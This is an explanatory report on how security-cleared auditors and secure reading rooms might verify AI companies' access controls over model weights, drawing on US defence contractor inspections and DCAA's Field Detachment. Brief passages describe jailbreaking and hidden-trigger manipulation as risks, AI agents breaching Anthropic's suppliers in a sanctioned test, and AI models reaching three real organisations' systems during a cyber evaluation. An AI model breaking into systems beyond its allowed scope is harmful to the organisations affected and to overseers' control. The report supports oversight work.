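# Security-cleared auditors and secure reading rooms as a way to check AI companies' internal controls

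## Why AI companies object to outside auditors, and what an audit must see

The most valuable product of an AI company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is its model weights, the numbers that a model learned in training. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model without its owner. The company therefore has internal access controls, which are the rules, software settings and records that determine which of its own people can reach its models, weights and logs, and for what purpose. People outside the company mostly have to trust that these controls exist and work. An outside auditor could check them, but the companies object that letting an auditor in is itself dangerous. The auditor would learn the security architecture (how the company's defences are built and connected, including where they are weak) and might gain access to the weights. The auditor would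 also learn trade secrets, information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

The same objection has come up in other fields, and some of them answer it by vetting the auditor. A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. A facility clearance is a similar decision that a company or site may hold or use such information. A cleared auditor may examine classified work, but only under the need-to-know rule, which limits even cleared people to what a particular task requires. Courts and companies have also used secure reading rooms, physical or virtual, where outsiders may examine material but not freely copy it or take it away. They may instead limit what is released, by redaction (removing passages before someone else sees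 a document) or by publishing only the auditor's conclusion. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. A dispute followed over what these evaluators may publish.

### What outsiders can check

Some outside checking was already routine by then. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialist organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular test models for particular dangerous abilities. Companies also buy standard security certifications, such as ISO and SOC 2, and post them on their websites. The paper found little evidence of outside assurance that covered a company's organisational controls or its compliance with its own safety framework. The checks also largely left out the use of powerful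 models inside the company before release. The test results and security certificates therefore didn't show outsiders who in the company could switch off the safeguards.

That gap matters because AI could help a few people abuse a company's power. Until now, anyone who wanted to turn a large organisation to a bad purpose has needed many people to cooperate, and people can refuse, resign or talk to journalists. A model that does the work of a large staff weakens this check. An executive, or a handful of engineers with the right permissions, could run a version without its safeguards, use it to break into a rival's network or compile files on critics, and leave no record for a board, court or regulator to find later. Access controls guard against this, but the people at the top are best placed to relax them, so their own assurance is worth less here than on most subjects.

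A company might claim that no one person there can copy the weights, and that no one person can run a model without leaving a log. The claim may well be true, but outsiders can't tell it apart from the same claim made by a company where three administrators can each do both.

### The objections at their strongest

A description of a company's defences helps an attacker. Someone who breaks into a company spends much of their effort finding out which systems hold what, which accounts reach them, and which alarms cover which doors. A thorough audit records all of this, including the weaknesses. Even if the auditor is honest, the description sits on the auditor's own computers, which may be easier to break into than the company's, and an audit firm with five AI companies as clients holds five such descriptions. The harm from a leak is indirect, because the attacker still has to use the description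 to steal something, and the description becomes less useful as the company changes its passwords, which takes an afternoon, and its network, which takes closer to months. But the company has to learn of the leak to make those changes, and a fast attacker can use a description that stays accurate for a few weeks to take something the company can never get back.

If someone copies a model's weights, the original file stays in place, so the owner may not notice, and no one can recall the copy. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to selected external researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protections. Anyone with such a copy can retrain it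 to remove its refusals, and the developer can't cut off their access by suspending an account. The commercial loss shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one, but the stolen model keeps its capabilities.

Searching auditors at the exit can't stop them leaving with what they remember. A good engineer could save a rival a great deal of money by remembering how a company trains its models, which data it uses and in what order, and which ideas it tried and dropped. Few people are qualified to assess these systems, and they are the same people a rival would like to hire. Hurel and colleagues call the danger capability reconstruction, meaning that someone learns enough about the training process to build the same model or a similar one. They give the example of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, over information about the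 data centres where Google trains its models. The paper cites no similar case involving an assessor. The harm would be hard to prove and impossible to reverse, although the information loses value as the field moves on. A company that shows its methods to outsiders carelessly can also lose the right to sue over them, because information counts as a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it.

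Some of the reluctance has reasons other than security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, says that AI companies are reluctant to give the European Union's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company may have understandable reasons to limit what a body with legal powers over it can see, but vetting auditors and using secure reading rooms will not address that objection.

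### How one taskforce rated the risks

The paper by Hurel and colleagues, which RUSI published in May 2026, is the most systematic attempt to sort these dangers. It came from a taskforce that drew on 39 experts and held three online workshops between October and December 2025, with support from Google. Participants included AI companies, evaluators, security specialists, and people from government and civil society.

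The paper lists seven categories of risk. Three concern the model itself: theft, capability reconstruction and manipulation (altering the model, for instance by planting a hidden trigger). The fourth is jailbreaking, which gets round a model's safety rules without changing the model. The other three are ordinary security risks that any bank would also face: accidental exposure, stolen login credentials, and access that stays open after the work has ended. The paper describes weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks.

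A matrix in the paper then rates how much each kind of evaluator access contributes to each of these risks. The paper's summary gives six kinds of access, but the table has eight rows. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that an attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps, and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. Read access to a model's internals, including its weights, is rated high for model theft. The ability to send the model questions is rated medium, because someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation on them. Access to training data is rated high for capability reconstruction, and access to the computing infrastructure is rated high for stolen credentials. The paper describes the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical, so the matrix is better read as organised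 expert judgement than as a measurement of how often these attacks happen.

Most of the remedies come from ordinary security practice. Evaluators would pass a personnel screening and a check of their organisation's security before getting access. They would log in with hardware keys, see only what the task required, and lose access automatically on a set date. Their contracts would oblige them to destroy data and report breaches. For work on the weights, the paper suggests secure enclaves and environments that allow no export. Secure enclaves are hardware-protected parts of a computer that can prove what software they are running and whose contents the computer's operator cannot read. The developer would be responsible for the technical measures, and both sides would be responsible for most of the procedures and contracts. The recommendations in RUSI's online summary of *Developing a Framework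 for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* begin with a warning not to let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation.

All of this concerns the testing of models by private evaluators and independent researchers. The paper excludes government regulators from its scope and contains little on auditing the company as an organisation, which would be needed to check the claim about copied weights and unlogged models. The matrix's row on configuration, meaning the settings that shape a system without changing its weights, comes fairly close because its notes mention badly set permissions. But that row has no high ratings, and no rating at all for model theft.

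Gomez and colleagues, who write about organisations, give the companies' objection some support. They rate the risk to information security as low when a company's own staff carry out an audit, medium when staff and outside specialists share the work, and high when an outside firm does all of it. They also grant that an in-house team can appear to lack independence. They favour the shared arrangement for its flexibility. Under it, the most sensitive material can stay with the internal auditors while outsiders work from validated answers and checklists. This seems sensible for most purposes, but it is weakest when the company's own leaders are under suspicion, because the outsiders then depend on answers from people who work for those leaders.

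### The break-in of October 2026

Outside connections do add exposure, as Anthropic found in October 2026. Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to search for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's programme for outsiders who look for security flaws. By Cathedral's account, the agents found a way in within 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that they got in through software Anthropic had bought from other firms for sales, personnel and IT work, and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and staff chat messages about advanced models.

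Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said these did not include model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. It also said that Cathedral had tried for days to break Anthropic's own software, and failed, before turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic said it had cut off the access the same day. The two companies still disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed everything it did. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, read the draft report at the Washington Post's invitation. He thought the problem was hard and common to many companies, but that Anthropic could have handled it better, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

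The episode partly supports the companies, since an audit firm with a standing login would be one more supplier of this kind. But Cathedral's agents got in without any auditor's map. What they reached included chat messages about advanced models, the sort of material companies worry about when they cite trade secrets, and Anthropic had exposed those messages to outside software to run an office. Companies evidently accept some risk of this sort when the service is useful to them. In designing an audit, the auditor's connection to the network matters most. An auditor who reads documents on a company machine, in a company room, opens no new path into the network, whereas a shared folder or a remote login does.

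Outsiders can also cause trouble through misunderstandings. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the internet open, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Nobody stole anything from Anthropic, and any harm fell on the three organisations, two of which had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

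### What the auditor would need

The company in the earlier example says that no one person can copy its weights or run an unlogged model. The first half of that claim describes what security engineers call two-person control, in which an action goes ahead only if a second person approves it. Such a rule can fail in mundane ways. An administrator may hold two accounts and approve their own request. A backup of the weights may sit on a server that the rule does not cover. Someone may be able to switch the rule off for ten minutes, or to delete the log entries that show it was off. Many companies also keep an emergency account for major outages, and using it may not require anyone's approval.

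An auditor can't learn any of this from a written policy. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit agency that hackers breached in 2017. It had documented risk registers and incident procedures but had not patched known vulnerabilities. An auditor would therefore want several kinds of evidence, each of which would disclose some confidential information.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What a leak would give away |
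|---|---|---|
| Permission lists | Who can read the weights or start a model, and who can add names to the list | Which employees an attacker should target |
| System settings | Whether software enforces the second approval, and who can turn it off | How the defences work, and their gaps |
| A sample of logs | Whether real copies and real runs carried two names and left a record | Project names, working patterns, perhaps the text of prompts |
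| Interviews | Emergency routes and habits that no document mentions | Methods, and whatever people let slip |
| A live demonstration | Whether one person's attempt fails, and whether the log shows it | What sets off the alarm, and how fast anyone responds |

The choice of sample matters as much as the evidence. If the company picks the week of logs and the employee for the demonstration, the auditor sees only how the controls work at their best. It is better for the auditor to name an engineer on the day and ask that person to try copying a dummy file with the same protections as the weights, then try starting a model with logging turned off. Both attempts should fail and appear in a log that the engineer cannot edit. Even then, the result covers only the routes tried that day. Gomez and colleagues judge that logging and access controls change more slowly than models do, so these findings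 should stay valid longer than test results on a model.

Nothing in the table requires the auditor to read the weights, which are a long list of numbers and don't show who can copy them. The auditor does need to know where every copy is stored, and the company can show that a particular file is the real model by computing a checksum (a short code derived from a file's contents) while the auditor watches. The most serious of the three fears, that an auditor will steal the model, therefore has little bearing on this kind of audit. The risk of exposing the company's methods is also smaller, because the company can black out the text of prompts in the logs and leave the names, times and approvals that the auditor needs.

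An auditor of access controls needs to see the security architecture, though not the weights themselves. A permission list for one storage system does not show who can access the weights if a second system that nobody mentioned also holds a copy. The auditor therefore needs a full account of where the copies are, what connects to them, and who administers each part. That account would include much of what an attacker would most like to know, and the scale of access that Hurel and colleagues use puts the security architecture in its top tier, alongside the weights.

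## Government inspections of American defence contractors

Thousands of American companies that do classified work for the government, often on their own premises, already show outsiders much of how their internal controls work. Government inspectors check who has access to the secrets, how the computers are set up and where the defences are weak. The public mostly sees only totals from these inspections.

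The inspections are part of the National Industrial Security Program, which an executive order created in 1993 to replace agencies' separate schemes. Its binding rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense (DOD), does most of the inspecting. It covers an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of the government's classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an April report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. DCSA works for DOD and 35 other agencies, and oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems. Its inspectors look only at security, while other government auditors check what the contractors charge.

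### One contractor's review

Suppose a company designs radar parts and keeps secret drawings on a computer at its own plant. To get its facility clearance, it needed a government customer or another cleared contractor to sponsor it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it must have a senior manager who answers for the site, a security officer who runs the protective measures, and an official who runs its insider-threat programme, which looks for employees who might misuse their access. One person may hold more than one of these posts, but each holder needs a clearance at the same level as the site's. Someone must also manage the security of that computer.

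At least once a year, the company inspects its own classified work, classified computers and insider-threat programme, and writes a formal report on what it found and fixed. It has to keep the report until after the government's next review, so the inspectors can read it. The senior manager also certifies to the government in writing each year that the self-inspection took place and that the company has corrected the problems it found, and so can't later blame the security officer for keeping quiet if the certificate is false.

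DCSA then decides when to visit. DOD guidance sets a baseline of 12 months between visits for sites that hold classified material or have foreign owners whose influence the government has had to limit, and 18 months for other sites. In practice, a local field office chief sets the order of visits with the help of a software tool that scores each site on 17 indicators of risk. Sites working on technologies that foreign governments want tend to come first. When an inspection begins, DCSA already has a record of the weaknesses it found last time, and its computer specialists have reviewed the documents in which the company described the controls on its classified system.

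The company usually gets notice of the visit, although DCSA may arrive unannounced. At a small site with no classified material, one inspector can finish in a day. The radar company would get a larger team, including a computer specialist. According to DCSA's 2021 description of its method, the inspectors follow the work on the company's classified contracts from beginning to end with the staff who do it. They discuss how a spy might approach the site and whether the company's measures would stop one. They may also interview employees in private, enter any area the company controls and open any container there. With a company representative present, they can look inside cabinets that are not approved for classified material to see whether they hold any.

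These visits find problems that the paperwork misses. One inspector told GAO that when inspectors returned to sites after the pandemic, they found many tasks undone, including software patches and updates. Participants in eight of GAO's twelve discussion groups with DCSA field staff said that visits were critical for finding breaches of the rules, and one estimated that 90 per cent of problems were found that way. That figure is one inspector's impression, but the Equifax breach also suggests that paperwork misses problems.

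At the end of the inspection, DCSA rates the company superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process* explains that the rating covers compliance with the operating manual, management support, staff awareness and cooperation with the wider security community. A site with no critical or systemic weakness and no serious security issue gets at least "satisfactory".

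If the radar company is rated satisfactory or better, it has 15 days to agree in writing with DCSA on how it has dealt with any vulnerabilities, and 30 days for administrative findings. The inspectors should complete a second, formal review within 120 days of a marginal rating, or within 30 days of an unsatisfactory one. DCSA can also invalidate the clearance, which bars the company from new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the customer agrees. If the company can't or won't fix the problems, DCSA can revoke the clearance. This ends the company's classified work, and it must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

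### Who learns the result

The company learns its rating, and its government customers learn of a poor one. DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service (DSS 2016), explained that it would notify customers of a marginal or unsatisfactory rating and that they could then suspend the work. Customers may see little else. Military officials told GAO that they have only limited access to DCSA's database and struggle to see whether the companies on their own contracts comply.

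Every two weeks, DCSA headquarters circulates within the agency a spreadsheet drawn from its web-based records system, with tabs for active facilities, security violations and open vulnerabilities across the whole country. A thief who copied it would have a list of sites with unrepaired weaknesses, even if the entries were too brief to show how to exploit them. This is the same danger as an audit firm holding five companies' secrets, on a much larger scale. GAO mentions no leak from the inspectors or their database, but it was studying staffing, risk management and software rather than looking for leaks, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that there were none.

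The public learns very little about any one company. Under DOD's manual for government staff, *National Industrial Security Program* (2018), officials mark reports about contractors, such as reports of missing classified material, "for official use only". If someone requests one under the Freedom of Information Act, officials decide whether an exemption lets them withhold it. The Department of the Air Force's *National Industrial Security Program* (2026) reprints the manual word for word, with additions for its own staff. A contractor also may not use its clearance in advertising, except to recruit people who need clearances themselves.

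DCSA reports that 99 per cent of facilities meet the standard for at least a satisfactory rating. This might mean that almost every contractor guards its secrets well or that the pass mark is low, and outsiders can't tell which without the reasons behind the ratings. DCSA calls the process collaborative, with an emphasis on solving problems. That probably makes companies more willing to show their weaknesses, but it also makes the pass rate harder to trust. If an AI auditor published only "satisfactory", readers likewise couldn't tell whether the company's controls were good or the standard was low.

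### What the inspectors found in fiscal 2025

According to GAO, DCSA completed 4,634 reviews in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, some of them remotely. It had 479 people working on industrial security, 329 of them in the field, and spent $163.2 million. That comes to about $35,000 a review, but the true cost must be lower because the money also pays for other work, including developing a new database.

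DCSA recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in the year. A failure to follow the rules is a violation if it could reasonably lead to the loss or exposure of classified information. Most of the 815 were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. Contractors reported most of the violations themselves, as the rules require, so the scheme depends heavily on self-reporting.

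Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that someone could exploit to get at classified information. Inspectors find most of them during reviews. At the end of September 2025, 1,032 were open. The largest group, 231, concerned procedures, and 204 concerned training and briefings. Another 162 concerned decisions about who may see classified information, including whether employees had a valid need-to-know and whether the company kept accurate records of their access. This category is the closest in the data to an AI company's internal access controls. A further 111 concerned computer systems.

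GAO's appendices show how long the problems lasted:

| Days | Violations closed, by time taken | Vulnerabilities still open, by age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 139 | 310 |
| 31 to 60 | 205 | 328 |
| 61 to 90 | 101 | 169 |
| 91 to 199 | 111 | 172 |
| 200 or more | 20 | 53 |
| Total | 576 | 1,032 |

Contractors and DCSA took an average of 67 days to investigate and close a violation, and the 239 violations still open at the end of the year had been open for about 101 days on average. The vulnerability column, by contrast, covers only known weaknesses that were still unrepaired on one date, so it can't show how long a typical repair takes. Of those weaknesses, 225 had been open for more than three months, and one for more than 1,000 days.

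These tables are a useful precedent for an AI company worried about exposing its security architecture. The public can learn from them that contractors often get access decisions wrong, at what rate, and how long some of the problems last, but an attacker can't learn which facilities are weak, because the totals cover 12,500 of them. There are only a few leading AI companies, so if a report said that one of them had three open weaknesses in its access controls, people would immediately start guessing which one.

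The bigger failing is coverage. In fiscal 2023, 9,611 sites were due for a review and DCSA completed 3,618, a little over a third. The number of reviews has since risen by more than a quarter but is still far below that year's requirement. DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. GAO doesn't explain how the officials calculated this, and sites that wait longer may differ from the rest. But DCSA tries to visit the riskiest sites first, so the effect of delay could be larger than their estimate.

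In 2023 DCSA asked for more money, and its preferred option would have added 436 posts to a workforce of 394. By September 2025 the Pentagon office that supervises DCSA had adopted none of the options. Officials there said the request lacked sufficient data and was only loosely tied to policy requirements. GAO recommended that DOD either accept the risk openly, for instance by lengthening the time between reviews, or act to reduce it, and DOD agreed. Checking a handful of AI companies would take far fewer people, but the inspectors at each company would need to be as skilled as the engineers they were checking.

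### The remote centre for lower-risk sites

DCSA has also tried to save effort by doing some of its oversight remotely. In 2019 it set up the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center for companies whose staff see classified information only at government sites or other contractors' premises. The centre handles about 5,000 facilities, or 40 per cent of the programme, and in June 2025 it had 11 civil servants and 47 contract staff. It answers companies' questions and carries out remote reviews, of which it did 100 in fiscal 2025. DCSA planned 800 to 1,200 for fiscal 2026, with eight more people on loan from the regions.

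GAO asked DCSA's field staff about the centre in April and May 2025. It held 12 focus groups, three in each of the agency's four regions. The 80 participants made up about 24 per cent of the regional workforce. Each region had one group for inspectors, one for computer specialists and counterintelligence agents, and one for managers. GAO invited all the managers and chose the other invitees at random from a mix of more and less experienced staff. One analyst sorted the comments into themes and a second checked the sorting.

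Participants in all 12 groups criticised the centre. They complained that it had too few people, answered companies slowly or with stock replies, and did little to reduce risk. One said that every site they took back from the centre was "a mess". The centre's leaders agreed that they were short of staff, and said they could count outputs such as alerts but found it difficult to measure whether security had improved.

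This evidence has limits. GAO counted a theme for a group if at least one person in it raised the point, so "all 12 groups" could mean as few as 12 of the 80 people. The field staff also had an interest in the answer, since the centre had taken over part of their work and they wanted more inspectors in the regions. GAO did not compare the results of remote reviews with those of visits to similar sites. It concluded only that DCSA had never properly assessed the centre and should do so.

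Even so, the complaints deserve attention from anyone designing an audit for an AI company. A remote review relies on the documents and answers that the company sends, much like the shared arrangement that Gomez and colleagues favour. In six of the focus groups, DCSA staff said that a poor self-inspection usually meant there were problems to find. Some described reports that companies had "pencil whipped", meaning that someone had filled in the form without really looking, even though the companies knew an inspector might visit and open the cabinets.

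### Whose secrets the inspectors see

The comparison with AI companies is weakest on ownership. The government controls the radar company's secret drawings, even if the company's own engineers drew them, and the inspector works for the government, so the company can hardly object to the inspector learning what is in them. An AI company owns its weights and training methods, and an outside auditor would have no prior connection to them.

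The rules contain little about a contractor's own business secrets. The Code of Federal Regulations has a category for sensitive but unclassified government information, but it expressly excludes information that a company holds in its own systems and did not obtain from the government or produce for it. A company must mark any report that contains information given in confidence. After a cyberattack, DOD can ask for equipment to examine, but the company only has to hand over what is needed to find out whether DOD's information was stolen. During a review, inspectors may look in every area the company controls, where they are bound to come across its own designs. The provisions on reviews include an instruction to avoid unnecessary intrusion into employees' personal belongings, but no similar instruction about trade secrets.

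Contractors' commercial secrets stay protected in these inspections mostly because the inspectors have no reason to study them, though other laws also restrict what officials may disclose. An auditor of an AI company's access controls could likewise avoid studying its training methods, but would have to examine its permission lists and network plans, because they are the subject of the audit.

The precedent is stronger for security architecture. The radar company bought its own alarms and set up its own computers, and a description of them would help a thief as much as a description of an AI company's defences would. Contractors routinely show these things to inspectors. The main difference is that a contractor may have to keep classified information on separate, dedicated computers, so an inspector can examine that system and learn little about the rest of the business. AI companies train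 and run their models on large working systems that many employees use every day, and a description of the defences there would reveal much more.

The contractor also has a strong reason to cooperate. It must take part in reviews to keep its clearance, and if it refuses, it loses its classified contracts. Inspectors' access to contractors' defences depends on this incentive at least as much as on the inspectors' own clearances. An AI company that turns an auditor away loses nothing comparable unless a law or an important customer makes the audit a condition of something the company wants.

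The inspections also differ in purpose, because they are meant to keep secrets from foreign governments and from employees who might pass them on, whereas the concerns about AI companies include how their leaders might misuse a model they are entitled to use. A contractor's senior manager must hold a clearance, and inspectors check that the site protects its secrets under that manager's authority. They don't check whether the manager might use the contractor's product, such as a radar, for private ends, which would be hard to do alone.

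Two parts of the scheme would still be useful against misuse by a company's own leaders. Federal agencies run hotlines on which a contractor's employees can report security problems without going through their managers, and the company has to tell its staff about them. The rules also allow a company to exclude a director or major shareholder who has no need for classified information. The board can pass a resolution that the person will not have access to it and cannot influence the classified work, and send the government a copy. The board of an AI company could pass a similar resolution denying its chief executive access to the model weights. An inspector with the permission lists could then check whether the company's systems enforced it.

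## Security-cleared auditors of American intelligence contractors

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), another part of DOD, checks what defence contractors charge, which DCSA's inspectors don't do. Even the bills for the most secret contracts, such as those for spy satellites, can reveal sensitive information, so for decades DCAA assigned these audits to a separate unit of cleared auditors called the Field Detachment.

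The Field Detachment of the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) began in 1958 inside the Air Force's audit agency, supporting contracts for airborne reconnaissance. It expanded in 1960, when the government created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, and it moved to DCAA in 1968. *Audit of the Defense Contract Audit Agency Field Detachment* (DoD OIG, 2017), by the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, gives this history and puts the staff at about 450 in November 2015. DCAA reported that the detachment had 400 employees for 750 contractors in fiscal 2017.

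### How an auditor gets into a secret programme

Much of the detachment's work concerned special access programmes. According to DOD's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the department sets one up when the threat to certain information is exceptional and ordinary classified handling won't protect it, or when a law requires one. Each programme approves its own people, so a Top Secret clearance alone isn't enough to get access. The government doesn't acknowledge that some of the programmes exist.

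Suppose the company that designs radar parts also makes one for a secret aircraft, and an auditor needs to check what it charges. Under the current DoD instruction, *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), someone already inside the programme must nominate the auditor and explain why the auditor needs to know about it. The auditor must hold a current Secret or Top Secret clearance, have an acceptable background investigation or be under continuous vetting, agree to possible random polygraph tests, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. An official with authority over the programme then approves or refuses the request. The previous DoD instruction, in force until 2024, limited access to the fewest people necessary but accepted oversight of the programme as a valid reason for access.

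The auditor reads the programme's records in a room that the government has accredited for them, and should write up the work on a computer approved for classified material. The room may belong to the customer. Notes that draw on classified papers are usually classified too, and the auditor has to mark them correctly. This is hard because several harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. A supervisor, who also needs access to the programme, reviews the work. The finished report goes to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract and decides what to do with the auditor's advice.

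The auditors mainly examine finances, checking whether the company incurred the costs it claims and whether its price estimates are sound. They interview employees to confirm the hours billed, and check that the materials the company charged for exist and went into the work. Under DCAA's audit manual, they also examine the company's policies for accounting, estimating and purchasing.

The Field Detachment's auditors don't test whether an engineer could copy the secret drawings, or whether a log would show it. Separate security inspectors check this at special access contractors, and DoD OIG has reviewed their work in a different report. Under the 2024 instruction, DCSA will stop doing its share of these inspections by July 2029, and the parts of DoD that manage the programmes will name other security offices to take over. The Field Detachment is therefore a precedent for admitting auditors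 to very secret work, but it offers little guidance on how to test access controls.

DCAA's audits are a better precedent than the DCSA inspections for handling trade secrets, though. A cost auditor has to study figures that belong to the company, such as what it pays its staff and suppliers. Under the manual, DCAA's auditors who pass such figures to GAO are to attach a warning that federal law protects the data from unauthorised disclosure.

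### What the Inspector General found in the auditors' offices

In 2015 DOD's Special Access Program Central Office, which oversees these programmes, asked the Inspector General for a full evaluation of the detachment's business and security operations. Between September 2015 and March 2017 the Inspector General's team interviewed staff at DCAA, the NRO and the detachment's headquarters, and visited several of its branch offices. The team compared the detachment's written procedures with DOD's rules, opened a selection of safes, and reviewed document logs, equipment lists, access requests and training records. It didn't choose its samples statistically, so the results can't show how common each problem was across the detachment. The report came out in June 2017 with 41 recommendations.

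In some branch offices the team found papers from different programmes in the same safe drawers, so an auditor cleared for one programme might come across another's papers. These offices had no written agreement setting out which security office was responsible for what, which DOD required before programmes shared a facility. Contact forms for the safes named people who no longer worked there. One small office kept the form recording a safe's combination inside a safe instead of storing the combination separately. The offices were accredited for intelligence material but not for special access programmes, so the auditors should not have been working on those programmes there.

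Nobody could say how many of the auditors had access to which programmes. The detachment had no list of these permissions, which is the first thing an auditor of an AI company's access controls would ask to see. Staff at one branch had arranged access directly with customers' security officers, without the knowledge of the detachment's leaders or security staff. Some people had access to programmes they weren't working on, and some former employees had never gone through the formal debriefing that ends access. In November 2015 the detachment set up an internal team to reconstruct the list, but the team's database left out some programmes, so the team had to ask employees what they remembered.

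The detachment's incident records were also poor. When the NRO shut down its classified network in August 2014, the details of security incidents before January 2015 were lost. The later log was incomplete. One entry said that staff had brought unauthorised electronic devices into a secure room, but gave no date or corrective action. Without such details, managers couldn't identify anyone who repeatedly broke the rules. The computer server rooms had no visitor logs. None of the employees whose training records the team sampled had taken the compulsory annual course on special access programmes in fiscal 2016. The detachment had not run the course for at least two years because DCAA's leaders had chosen a general course on information security instead.

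The published report describes no confirmed leak, but this is weak reassurance. The government redacted several passages about the consequences of these failures, and the missing incident records would make a leak hard to rule out. DOD treated the full report as "for official use only", and the web page announcing it, DoD OIG's *Audit of the Defense Contract Audit Agency Field Detachment* (2017), directs readers to a redacted copy. The public can still learn far more from that copy about the auditors' failings than about any contractor they audited.

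The detachment had known about many of these problems for years. In May 2012 inspectors from the Special Access Program Central Office listed seven areas of concern, including poor tracking of secret documents, out-of-date procedures, undocumented training and 27 open security incidents. The detachment's head of security told the Inspector General's team that she hadn't realised the visit was a formal compliance inspection, and the detachment's director said she was unaware of the 27 incidents. Between 2012 and 2015 the central office lent the detachment security staff for the equivalent of more than four years of full-time work.

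Stricter vetting would have prevented almost none of this, since the people involved already had clearances. The auditors' offices had become a second place where secrets could leak, and were run less carefully than the rules required. An audit firm working for AI companies would itself need to be inspected by someone with the power to require repairs. The security director of the central office told the detachment and its customers to use the customers' accredited rooms, and not to take programme material into unapproved ones. An AI company could insist on the same rule, so that the auditor's office never holds copies of its material.

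### Programmes missing from the audit plan

The Inspector General's other main finding was that most of the detachment's cleared staff and secure rooms were not being used for classified audits. Some auditors hadn't worked on a classified or special access assignment in more than three years. Some secure rooms stood empty except when cleared staff went in to log on to their accounts to keep them active. Many employees worked from home one to four days a week and could not handle classified papers on those days.

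DCAA's backlog of ordinary audits of contractors' past costs was part of the explanation. Its planning guidance for fiscal 2015 and 2016 made the backlog the top priority and did not single out secret programmes. The network shutdown also contributed. The NRO had authorised that system only for its own intelligence material, but the detachment had used it for several customers' work, including special access programmes. DCAA still hadn't chosen a replacement in May 2017. Auditors had to print classified papers at customers' and contractors' sites, which took longer and left them short of storage space. Supervisors withdrew requests for classified assignments.

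A more basic problem was that secrecy left the detachment planning audits from a list of contracts it couldn't check. It usually learned that a programme existed when a customer asked for an audit or for help with a bill. Some customers were not forthcoming, and let their own contracting officers review bills without the detachment. One branch knew of a large special access contract that was missing from DCAA's annual audit plan. The director said she couldn't guarantee that the detachment had identified every classified contract, and she and her senior colleagues lacked the access needed to look for others.

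Giving more managers access would help with planning but would also add people who could leak. The Inspector General recommended clearing a small group of leaders and branch managers. DCAA refused, saying the central office and the NRO had told it to limit the number of people with access. Limited access also affected supervision. In one case only one auditor in the detachment had access to a programme, so no supervisor there could properly review the work. DCAA replied that another cleared supervisor steps in when the usual one lacks access, and that it withdraws from an audit if it can't supervise it adequately. Withdrawing protects the quality of the audits DCAA does, but it may leave a programme unaudited.

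The central office's security director also complained in writing that in more than four years he had never had a clear answer about what programme information each type of audit required. Need-to-know can't work without that answer, because if auditors don't say which records they need, an owner of secrets can only guess how much to show them and has a good excuse to show too little.

The auditors found some missing programmes through their routine checks on labour costs. If an employee's hours went to a project that wasn't on the plan, the auditors could tell that the project existed, even if they couldn't learn what it was. This technique could be useful at an AI company, because a secret model left off the list given to an auditor would still use chips and electricity. The auditor could add up the computing time of every model run on the list and compare the total with what the company's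 data centres delivered. The company would need to explain a large gap.

### DCAA's reply and the end of the detachment

Anita Bales, then DCAA's director, agreed that some offices lacked sharing agreements, that incident records were missing and that DCAA hadn't dealt with everything from 2012. She read one finding as saying that the detachment followed none of DOD's rules, and denied it. She also rejected the claim that DCAA neglected secret contracts, arguing that much of a classified contract's cost consists of ordinary items such as overheads, which someone also has to audit. This is a fair point about how the auditors spent their time, but it doesn't answer the complaint about unknown programmes. Bales said that contracting officers have a duty to tell DCAA about new contracts, but DoD OIG pointed out that the rule she cited doesn't require them to say whether a contract includes classified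 work.

By the time the report came out, the Inspector General had closed three of the 41 recommendations. DCAA had reassigned the detachment's director, put security under the agency's own security officer, and given equipment managers the authority to correct their records. Another 27 counted as "resolved", which means only that officials had agreed to act or offered an acceptable plan. The other 11 were unresolved, including those on clearing more managers and buying a new classified computer system. DCAA promised to finish most of its fixes by early 2018.

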